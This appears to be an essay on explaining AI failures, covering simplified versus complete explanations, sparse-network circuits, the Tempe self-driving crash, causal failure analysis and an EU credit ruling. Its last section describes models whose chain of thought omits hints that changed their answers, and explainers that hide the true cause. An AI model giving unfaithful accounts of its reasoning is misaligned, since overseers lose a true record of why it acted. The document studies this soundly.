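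| Group | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| High truth, high coverage | A sample of the actual 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium truth, medium coverage | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | No |
| High truth, low coverage | A sample of the actual 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Low truth, high coverage | A rule with one feature that imitated the 100 | 15 | Yes |

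Every group except the low-coverage one also saw how certain the system was. The researchers scored participants' understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements they made about the recommender from the number of correct ones, then converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, people given the fullest explanations achieved three of the top four scores, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best. Only people with the fullest explanations correctly described how the system chose songs. The two groups with high coverage averaged 5.5 correct and 4.6 incorrect statements about the features the system used, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 in the other groups.

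Explanations with high truth did not help much unless they also had high coverage. People who saw the actual trees but little else had some of the lowest scores. The two groups that saw the actual trees also expressed uncertainty or asked for more information more often, an average of 7.0 times per person compared with 3.3 for the other groups.

The group whose explanations had low accuracy and high completeness rated them the most worth the effort, but it also included the three people who trusted them least. One participant could not understand why the explanations kept mentioning only loudness. This distrust was reasonable, since the system used many features. But people could not tell what was wrong with their explanations. This group rated theirs as slightly more accurate than complete, when they were actually more complete than accurate.

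When users find full explanations too much work, Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to make them less truthful before making them cover less. This may be acceptable for giving people a general idea of a music recommender, but it is poor advice for explaining a failure, because a simplified rule can be wrong about the cause. The study had only four or five people in each group, and it measured whether they understood the system, not whether they could find a fault in it. Still, it casts doubt on the assumption that the shortest explanation is the easiest to learn from.

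How people receive the detail also matters. In the user study *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who saw a detailed explanation all at once did not consistently write better critiques than people who saw a summary. People who could open the details step by step took in much more and reported a mental load similar to the summary groups'. This supports Gilpin and colleagues' proposal to let people ask for more detail, but people might not ask, because they found summaries more comfortable.

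### Persuasion and honest simplification

Gilpin and colleagues cite Herman's warning about people's preference for simple descriptions. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), Herman calls this problem "implicit human cognitive bias". The bias can build up over time as methods that suit human preferences get better scores, researchers publish those methods, and later work builds on them without separating their accuracy from their appeal. Herman warns that a large enough bias would prevent researchers from describing models accurately and transparently.

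*HIVE* (2021), a set of tests for explanations of image classifiers, provides some evidence for this concern. Participants who saw explanations preferred a model with explanations to one without, and they tended to believe that the model's predictions were correct. This belief is dangerous when a prediction is wrong, and a study that measured only preference would have missed it.

Gilpin and colleagues object on ethical grounds to winning trust with simplified descriptions only when users cannot understand the limitations. A hospital could honestly give doctors explanation A if it added that the explanation matches the network on 98% of scans but on none of the network's known errors. Without that warning, a doctor who read that the network follows the signs of disease would have good reason to trust a wrong label, and the fault would lie with whoever presented the explanation. Gilpin and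 colleagues likewise say that users may "justifiably" reach dangerous conclusions.

Readers can be warned about an explanation's limits only if somebody has measured them. Readers also have to understand the warning, and "98% fidelity" may reassure a doctor who does not know that the missing 2% are the errors.

### When an incomplete explanation is enough

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli (2022) argues that critics expect too much of explanations. He argues that an explanation can be enough to judge whether a decision was justified even if it is neither exhaustive nor faithful to a network's calculations. In many cases, it only needs to predict the system's behaviour reliably and give reasons in the terms people use to explain each other's behaviour, such as beliefs and aims.

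Zerilli's first argument is that machines are taking over decisions that people used to make, so the same standards should apply unless there is a reason to change them. If a council bans tall buildings, it is enough to know that the councillors wanted to protect local recreational facilities and believed the ban would do so. Nobody asks for scans of their brains. Human brains are at least as hard to follow as neural networks, so he sees little reason to demand more from the networks.

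Zerilli also argues that the two requirements are useful in themselves. A brief statement of reasons lets people understand a decision, and prediction lets them check that the decision was really based on those reasons. Suppose a tool that assesses prisoners for parole treats Hispanic heritage, or a sibling's conviction for union picketing, as a sign of high risk. A prisoner who learned this could challenge the decision without knowing anything about the tool's weights. Zerilli claims only that describing such a tool as having beliefs helps people predict and assess what it does, not that it literally has them.

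He accepts that people sometimes need a deeper explanation:

- The simple explanation may not predict the system's behaviour reliably.
- The system may be so simple that its output hardly counts as a decision.
- The reason may make no sense without further knowledge. One system linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively.
- The system may have malfunctioned, or its developers may want to control or improve it.

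Many failures are not malfunctions in the ordinary sense, so Zerilli's defence can still cover them, although the last case seems to exclude failures. The wolf classifier, for example, did what its training rewarded. Zerilli treats the explanation of its label as good enough, because anyone who learns that the label depended on snow can dismiss the label as unjustified.

The hospital example is a harder test of Zerilli's defence. Explanation A is brief, gives a sensible reason and predicts 98% of the network's outputs. A doctor who applied it to a healthy patient with a marked scan would conclude that the network had found signs of disease, and might accept the label. But Zerilli also says that the reasons should predict the same outcome if events were replayed. Explanation A predicts "healthy" for this patient, so it fails this requirement. His defence therefore works for failures if people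 test the explanation on the failed case rather than rely on its average accuracy. Explanation B passes, and the doctor can reject the label without knowing anything more about the network.

Correcting a failure, however, requires an explanation that is true of the network, as Zerilli's own exception for malfunctions and improvement suggests. He describes an explanation that cites race as the reason for a high risk score when the model actually uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. He considers this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. It could help a prisoner or regulator show that the scores follow racial lines. But an engineer who tried to fix the model by removing race would find no such input.

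### Better explanations of the same length

The trade-off would matter less if researchers could make explanations more complete without making them longer. One way to do this is to understand the network better. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure the benefit of better understanding by turning explanations into mathematical proofs.

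Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs. The researchers studied one model and found that it attends much more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. They then used this explanation to prove a minimum level for a model's accuracy. For any part of the model that the explanation did not cover, they had to assume the behavior that would lower accuracy the most.

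A proof that runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, needs no understanding and gives the exact accuracy. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip most of the work:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

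In the first three rows, shorter proofs give weaker guarantees. The proofs in the last two rows are about the same length, but the refinement doubles the guarantee. The refinement relies on knowing that some quantities inside the model hardly vary. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number. When that number is low, the parts are 0 and 10, and when it is high, they are 10 and 0, so the sum is always 10. A proof that takes the worst value of each part separately guarantees only 0 + 0 = 0. If the researchers know that the second part depends almost entirely on that number, they can combine the two parts first and guarantee 10 with little extra work.

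Gross and colleagues also found that, even among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for models that their simplified description fitted more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to assess how accurate and simple any explanation of a network's mechanism is. However, length here means the amount of work a computer does, so a short proof can still be hard for a person to read.

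The proofs are less useful for explaining particular failures. A guarantee of 95.3% means that the network gets at most 4.7% of inputs wrong, which is nearly 60 times the true error rate of 0.08%, and it does not identify which ones. The method may also be hard to extend to large networks. Small unexplained errors may cancel out in practice, but unless a proof can show this, it must allow for the worst case, in which they add up. In some of Gross and colleagues' proofs, this reduced the guarantee to almost zero.

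### Networks that are easier to describe

Another approach is to build a network with less to explain. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

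The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it, replacing the activity of everything else with its average. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same error on its training task. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections.

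Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict failures. One model had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. Its circuit detected opening brackets and averaged this signal over all the preceding text, and the model wrote two brackets if the average was high enough. The same number of opening brackets gives a lower average in a longer text, so the model can leave out the second closing bracket. If the threshold is 0.15, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly writes two closing brackets. Two in 20 tokens give 0.1, and the model wrongly writes only one.

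The full model did make this mistake on long lists. It also wrote two brackets after a simple list if an earlier comment in the code contained unmatched opening brackets. These failures are strong evidence for the explanation because the researchers predicted them from a circuit they had found on other inputs. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists, so the weakness was not unique to sparse models.

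Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues have not kept the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect to train frontier models this way. They have begun to link sparse models to existing ordinary ones so that people could use the sparse models to explain the ordinary ones, but the results are preliminary.

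Later work has cast doubt on how complete the small circuits are. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the method on other tasks and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the search also assembled a circuit for a nonsense task that the model apparently did not perform: continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 parts were enough to do this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

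In another of Drori's tests, the model had to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun that matched the first person named, in this case "him" for Leo. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The second method fails when both people have the same gender. Many of the circuits almost always failed on same-gender sentences, while the model was right 81% of the time. An engineer who relied on one of these circuits would have predicted failures that mostly did not happen.

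Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. The experiments also set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activity. Drori thinks using the average may produce larger but more faithful circuits. If so, part of the apparent gain in simplicity came from making the circuits less faithful.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of searching for circuits. For each weight, a language model wrote a short rule for when it matters, for example when the current word is "import" or "from". The researchers then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this should preserve the model's performance, while removing the weight only where the rule applies should not. They also required the rule to apply to no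 more than half of the text, and tested it on text that the language model had not seen.

By Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's strictest test, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model and 9.6% of those in a sparse model of Drori's had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training therefore gave a much larger share of weights a reliable rule, although most still had none. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the rules specify when a weight matters, not what it computes. An engineer could use them to find weights that might be involved in a failure, but would still have to work out what those weights did wrong.

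Researchers may not always need a separate network to find small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of an ordinary language model's neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Neurons are part of the original network, so an explanation that uses them does not depend on how well a replacement imitates that network. Researchers still have to find out what each neuron does, however.

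## Explainability, and answering why a system failed

We can explain the hospital network briefly and almost completely by saying that it follows the signs of disease except when a marker is present. But a patient whom the hospital treated for a disease she did not have might still ask why nobody had noticed the marker, or what would have led to a different diagnosis. Explainability requires that someone can answer such questions and that other people can check the answers.

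### Two questions and two audiences

In *Explaining Explanations to Society*, Gilpin, Testart and colleagues argue that people should be able to ask why an automated system produced a given output and how that output could have been different. For a rejected loan applicant, the answers may involve attributes the applicant can change, such as income, or cannot, such as ethnicity. An applicant who learned that the refusal was based on ethnicity could not use the answer as advice, but could use it to challenge the decision.

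Gilpin, Testart and colleagues distinguish "inside" explanations from "outside" ones. Inside explanations are for people who develop AI, and help them to debug a system or test its reliability. Outside explanations are for everyone else, including the people a decision affects, and they have to be understandable, true to the model and able to answer why-questions. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues think that nearly all existing methods produce inside explanations. They list what each kind of method can and cannot answer:

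| What the method explains | Question it can answer | Questions it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| How the network processes an input | Why did this input lead to this output? | Why did these parts of the input matter most? How could the output change? |
| How the network represents information | What information does the network contain? | Why does that information matter to the output? How did the network learn it? |
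| The system's own behaviour, as part of its output | How does the network account for this output? | What information contributed to the output? How could the network produce a different one? |

If covering the snow in a photograph changes the label from "wolf" to "husky", an engineer has learned one way to change the output. Finding out why the snow mattered so much is harder, because the reason is in the training photographs, which a saliency map of one picture cannot show.

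The problem is worse in systems with many components. After a self-driving car crashes, the police, insurers and injured people want to know why it happened and who is accountable. The error may be in one component, or it may be an inconsistency between several, which is much harder to find. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues used a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, as their example while it was still under investigation.

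### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that a division of Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car was being tested, and an Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and, 20 months later, gave a detailed account of the causes in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

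When the car's sensors detected an object, the system classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane usually continues along that lane. If the classification changed, the system discarded the past positions and started again. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary.

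The car's records show that radar first detected the woman and that her later classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
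| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system tracked the woman from 5.6 seconds before the impact until the crash. But each time it changed her label, it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. When it kept a label long enough to use her past positions, it combined them with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

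At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber had programmed the system not to brake for the first second of an emergency, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, but the system did not alert her when it began.

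After the delay, the system would check whether braking as hard as Uber's limits allowed could prevent the collision, and would brake that hard only if it could. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking could make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

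The operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she said she had been monitoring the driving system's interface and using neither of her phones. The interface was a tablet that recorded every touch, and its log showed she had not used it at that time. Records from a streaming service showed her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Her explanation was easy to understand and plausible, and the investigators could check it because they had records from other sources.

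The NTSB also examined the company. Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators at work. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan. It had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

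The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the failure of the operator, who was distracted by her phone, to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and lack of precautions against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to pay less attention to an automated system that rarely fails. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

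### What would have prevented the death

The investigation answered the second of Gilpin, Testart and colleagues' questions, about how the outcome could have been different, in several ways:

| Change | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive operator | NTSB analysis of sight lines and the car's braking | Two to four seconds to notice the woman and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce the impact |
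| The Volvo's own emergency braking left on | Volvo's simulation of 20 variations in the woman's movement | No collision in 17 variations, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three |
| Uber's software from September 2018 | Uber's simulation | Braking starts more than four seconds before the original impact, and there is no collision |

Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and both companies had an interest in the results. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and found that a standard car of the same model avoided a collision or slowed down considerably.

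Removing the one-second delay would probably not have been enough. From the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, travelling at 19.3 m/s. If it had immediately braked at Uber's limit of 7 m/s², its speed at that point would have been:

v = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s

This is about 18 mph, less than half the actual speed, but the car would still have hit her. The estimate is too low, because Uber limited how quickly the braking could increase. The delay therefore helps explain how hard the car hit her more than why it hit her.

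Any one of several changes would probably have prevented the crash, so the evidence does not show that the operator's distraction was more of a cause than the disabled brakes or the discarded positions. Calling one of them the probable cause and the others contributing factors is partly a choice of emphasis. A developer who read only the first half of the NTSB's conclusion might replace the operator and leave the software unchanged.

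Gilpin, Testart and colleagues had given a different account of the crash. Citing a news report from May 2018, they wrote that the cause was thought to be a false positive in the component that monitored the pedestrian. They suggested that changing this component's sensitivity might have helped, or that the system might have detected her with more certainty in daylight. This account was plausible and answered both questions, but the NTSB's findings show that it was mostly wrong. The system detected her with radar and lidar, which send out their own signals and so depend much less on daylight than cameras do. False alarms were relevant only because Uber had introduced the delay to deal with them. Adjusting the sensitivity would not have changed the rule that discarded her past positions.

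A perfect explanation of the classifier would not have explained the death either. Suppose a saliency map showed that the wheels and frame led the system to output "bicycle". That would explain the label, which was plausible for a woman pushing a bicycle, but not why the system expected the bicycle to travel along the next lane, why the car did not brake, or why the only person who could have intervened was watching television. These all depended on decisions made outside the classifier.

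The NTSB's report attributes the misclassification in one place to a design that did not allow for people crossing outside crosswalks, and in another to the general difficulty of identifying objects. Neither reason explains why the lidar data produced "other" 1.5 seconds before impact and "bicycle" 0.3 seconds later. Uber could fix much of the problem without knowing why. It changed the system to keep an object's past positions when the label changes, which makes a wrong label less dangerous whatever its cause.

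### Components that give reasons

Investigators needed many months to work out what each part of the system had done. *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) proposes building systems whose components each produce an internal explanation as they operate. This explanation gives the reasons for the component's behaviour and what they depend on, in a symbolic language that all the components share. The system uses these explanations to make higher-level decisions and combines them into a system explanation, a mostly causal chain of reasoning that people can read in more or less detail.

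If the components disagree, the system has to reconcile their explanations. For instance, the self-driving car in Gilpin's *Explaining Explanations in AI* veers because the evidence from its lidar outweighs the inconsistent output of its cameras.

The same approach might have helped in Tempe. The labels kept changing, but the recorded positions showed one object moving across the road. With a rule that a vehicle cannot turn into a bicycle within a few seconds, the system could have rejected the labels as unreliable and predicted the woman's path from her positions alone. Its explanation might have been "Braking because an object of uncertain type is crossing the road", which would have been useful to the operator at the time and to investigators later.

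However, someone would have had to write that rule before the crash and make it strict enough to catch this case without making the car brake constantly for shadows and plastic bags. Uber added the delay because of this same problem. The quality of the system explanation also depends on the internal explanations from its components. A neural network outputs a label and a score without reasons, so a component based on one needs a method for turning its calculations into reasons. That method could leave out the true cause, and the explanation of the whole system would then contain the same error. *Accountability Layers* is a brief outline and reports no experiments showing how often this happens.

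Gilpin also wants people to be able to correct explanations. When a person gives a wrong or irrelevant explanation, others can object and the person can change or retract it, but this usually isn't possible with machine-generated explanations. She proposes letting people add information to an explanation, such as annotations or a measure of confidence. For example, an investigator might note that the component reporting "bicycle" had given two other labels in the previous four seconds.

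Keeping explanations could also help after a crash. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a hypothetical collision between a self-driving car and another car while both are turning left at a junction without signals. If the self-driving car stores an explanation with each action, investigators can use it to help work out which car made the wrong decision, even without witnesses. But because the explanation would come from one of the cars involved, investigators would also need the original sensor data to check whether it was true, as they needed the tablet's log in Tempe.

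### Testing what caused a failure

Investigators who cannot see inside a system may still be able to change its surroundings in a simulation and run it again. Two papers from 2026, by researchers at King's College London and Rice University, use this approach to find the causes of particular failures. Both rely on the theory of actual causality, which concerns what caused a specific past event rather than what usually causes events of that type.

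Suppose two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest, and either match would have been enough to start the fire. Under actual causality, both matches are causes. The obvious test of a cause is whether the event would have happened without it. By this test neither match caused the fire, because the other match would still have burned the forest. The test fails when an event has more causes than it needs.

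The earlier paper, by Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, applies the theory to a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. Let V be all the obstacles in a run that ended in a crash. For any set S of these obstacles, let F(S) be 1 if the car crashes in the same way when only those obstacles are on the track, and 0 otherwise. A set S is a sufficient explanation if:

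F(S) = 1, and F(S′) = 0 for every smaller set S′ within S

In other words, these obstacles alone reproduce the crash, and no smaller selection of them does.

Elimelech and colleagues exclude obstacles that the car had not yet observed when it crashed, since these cannot have influenced its steering. They also define failing "the same way" as hitting the same obstacle. If they had counted any crash as the same failure, their method might have explained a different accident. They keep the shape of the track fixed.

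Trying every set of n obstacles takes 2ⁿ simulations, or 32,768 for 15 obstacles. Elimelech and colleagues therefore developed a faster search:

1. Remove random sets of obstacles and record which removals change the failure.
2. Discard any recorded set that contains a smaller one.
3. Give each obstacle a "responsibility" of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest remaining set that includes it. An obstacle that changes the failure when removed on its own scores 1, and one that does so only together with another scores ½.
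4. Starting from an empty track, add obstacles in order of responsibility until the original crash happens again.
5. If a shorter explanation is needed, test smaller selections of these obstacles.

The tests covered 32 crashes. On tracks with 15 obstacles, the exhaustive method needed a median of 1,152 simulations, fewer than the possible 32,768 because the car had not observed every obstacle. The faster search needed 399 when it used 200 random removals, and it found explanations of the same median size, three obstacles. Without the last step it needed 207, but the explanations had a median of 7.5 obstacles. With six obstacles, the exhaustive method needed 64 simulations, so the faster search was not worthwhile.

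A sufficient explanation is useful for reproducing a failure. An engineer can keep the three obstacles, vary everything else and collect more examples of a rare crash. But it does not establish how to avoid the crash, as Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, point out. They define a necessary explanation as a set N of obstacles whose removal from the original track changes the failure, when removing any smaller selection of them does not:

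F(V without N) = 0, and F(V without N′) = 1 for every smaller set N′ within N

In an example from Yaacov and colleagues, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient to reproduce the crash, but removing obstacle 3 alone would not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are sufficient too. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together prevents the crash, although those two could not have caused it by themselves. Removing obstacle 6 would also work, but that answer is trivial, like saying that the car would not have hit the woman in Tempe if she had not been there. In their experiments, Yaacov and colleagues did not allow the method to remove the obstacle that the car hit.

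Yaacov and colleagues adapted the faster search to find necessary explanations and tested it on 1,500 failures in two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles each. It needed 5% to 78% fewer simulations than the exhaustive method, depending on the track. In the more realistic simulator, MetaDrive, they note that running fewer simulations sometimes did not fully make up for the extra computation needed to estimate responsibility.

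They also used necessary explanations to find the smallest change that would prevent each failure. The method used a third of its 400 simulations to identify the obstacles that mattered, then moved only those. They compared it with random changes and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from simulated successes and failures. In LiteRacer, the simpler simulator, their method and the random changes always avoided the failure, while DeCaF sometimes did not. In MetaDrive, their method succeeded most often. In both simulators, its changes were nearly always the smallest. On one long, narrow track with 19 obstacles, for example, its average distance from the original scene was 0.34, compared with 0.62 for DeCaF and 1.43 for random changes. Smaller changes make better explanations because they include less that is irrelevant to the failure.

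### What a causal explanation of a black box omits

These explanations can be accurate without describing the neural network. They show that obstacles 1 and 3 led the car towards obstacle 6, but not what the network computed in response to them, or why its training produced this behaviour. This makes the method practical for a regulator who has no access to a company's code, provided the company supplies a simulator. It is less useful to an engineer who has to repair the network, because it identifies obstacles that the engineer can't remove from real roads.

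The definition of "necessary" is also weaker than the word suggests. A removal counts if it prevents the original failure, so in principle the car could miss obstacle 6 and hit obstacle 7 instead. An engineer who wants a safe run has to check for other failures separately. The results also depend on how well the simulator imitates the real system, and on the assumption that the same scene always leads to the same outcome.

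The choice of variables matters even more. If investigators had treated only the objects on the road as variables, the explanation for the crash in Tempe would have been the woman and her bicycle. To find the causes that Uber could change, they had to include the rule that discarded past positions, the disabled brakes and the operator's attention. If the simulations and the NTSB's analysis are right, changing any one of these would have prevented the crash, so each is a necessary explanation. People have to choose the variables before they can test them mathematically, and a company that chooses them for its own system may omit its own role in the failure.

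Yaacov and colleagues' model also treats obstacles as independent, which is reasonable for objects on a track. Uber's decisions were not independent. Using a single operator was more dangerous because Uber had switched off the Volvo's brakes, and switching off the brakes was more dangerous because the supervisors rarely watched the videos. Representing these connections would require a more complex causal model. Elimelech and colleagues plan to develop more complex models, mainly to represent how events unfold over time.

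### An explanation that is exact but unreadable

An Austrian credit case concerned what people can demand when a company has an exact explanation. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided what this means.

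Dun & Bradstreet had told CK her score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. This explanation was easy to read but appeared to be false. The score indicated very good credit, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Austrian court recommended that the company disclose much more, including the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated the same way over a year so she could check hers.

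The CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so that they can express their view of the resulting decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The law firm A&O Shearman's commentary *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that this goes further than the earlier official guidelines, which said only that companies did not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

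Under the judgment, a printout of a network's weights, however complete, is therefore not an acceptable explanation for the person affected. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", a readable account that does not match what the system did is not acceptable either. According to the press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to Gilpin, Testart and colleagues' second question, although the court suggests it as one option and does not require it in every case.

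CK could not easily tell whether a short explanation was true, and Dun & Bradstreet argued that the details were a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude trade secrets from the right of access. Because a single explanation does badly at being both readable and exact, this arrangement gives the person affected a version she can read and lets an authority or court with more time and expertise compare it with the exact one.

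The judgment applies to automated decisions about people that use their personal data, so it would not have given the NTSB any rights over Uber's software. It also assumes that the company knows the procedure it applied. A lender that used a deep network could give the authority every weight without either knowing why the network refused a particular applicant. To comply, the lender would have to find a short, accurate explanation, which may be difficult, or use a model it can explain.

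### What explainability requires when a system fails

An investigator first has to decide what counts as the system. For the patient the hospital wrongly treated, the system should include the network, the doctor who accepted its label, and the people who approved the network based on its average accuracy. Otherwise the explanation will stop at the marker and leave out, for example, that the doctor had no second test available, a problem that might be easier to fix than the network.

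Before anyone knows what evidence will matter, the hospital also has to keep the original scan with the marker still on it, the version of the network that read it, the network's output, and a record of what the doctor saw and did. If the hospital stored only a cropped scan and the network's own explanation, nobody could later test whether the marker caused the failure.

Anyone who claims that a change would have prevented the failure should specify what else stayed the same and what counts as a different outcome. An auditor can test the claim that the network would have output "healthy" without the marker by covering the marker and running the same version again. The claim that better training would have prevented the failure can't be tested until somebody specifies the training. The auditor should also be free to propose changes that the hospital did not consider.

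The patient, the engineer and the auditor need different amounts of detail, but the explanations they receive must not contradict each other. The patient's version might be two sentences about the marker, each of which the auditor can trace to the records. If the auditor finds a mistake, the hospital should correct the patient's version too and review any decisions that relied on it.

Even a full explanation does not settle who should bear responsibility. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues likewise accept that a system could provide an outside explanation without addressing who is responsible. Even if the hospital's records showed that the marker caused the wrong label and that the doctor could not have known, a court would still have to decide whether the hospital or the developer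 should compensate the patient.

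## When a model explains its own failure

After the crash in Tempe, investigators could check the operator's account of her actions against independent records. A language model will also explain a mistake if asked, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. These explanations are often the easiest to read, but nobody can tell from the words alone whether they are true.

### Bad processing or a bad explainer

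Gilpin and colleagues point out a difficulty in evaluating systems that explain themselves. The system produces both the output and the explanation, so a test of the explanation is also a test of the system. Suppose a classifier labels a husky as a wolf and prints a reason under the picture:

| Printed reason | If the reason is true | If the reason is false |
|---|---|---|
| "Because of the snow" | The network relied on the wrong feature, and the explainer reported it correctly | The explainer is faulty, and the network may have looked at the animal |
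| "Because of the pointed ears and grey coat" | The network looked at the animal and still got it wrong | The network may have relied on the snow, and the explainer hid it |

An engineer who has only the printed reason can't tell which column applies. The two faults need separate repairs, so the engineer doesn't know whether to add new training photographs to stop the network from relying on snow or to fix the explainer.

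The way developers train models to explain their own answers makes false explanations more likely. Gilpin and colleagues describe a system that answers questions about pictures, writes a sentence justifying each answer and highlights the relevant part of the picture. Both kinds of explanation did well in evaluations of user trust and explanation quality, but the system generates them after the network has produced its answer. Training on human-written explanations also rewards sentences that sound like a person's reasons, whether or not they describe how the network reached its answer.

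### Whether models mention the hints they use

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers or acts. There is more reason to believe it than an explanation written afterwards, because each new word depends on the words before it, so the written steps can affect the answer. But the model also does a lot of computation that doesn't appear in the text. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, so it can be unfaithful by omitting a part that affected the answer.

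Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One kind of hint was a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and another put the answer in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it:

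faithfulness ≈ (switches where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

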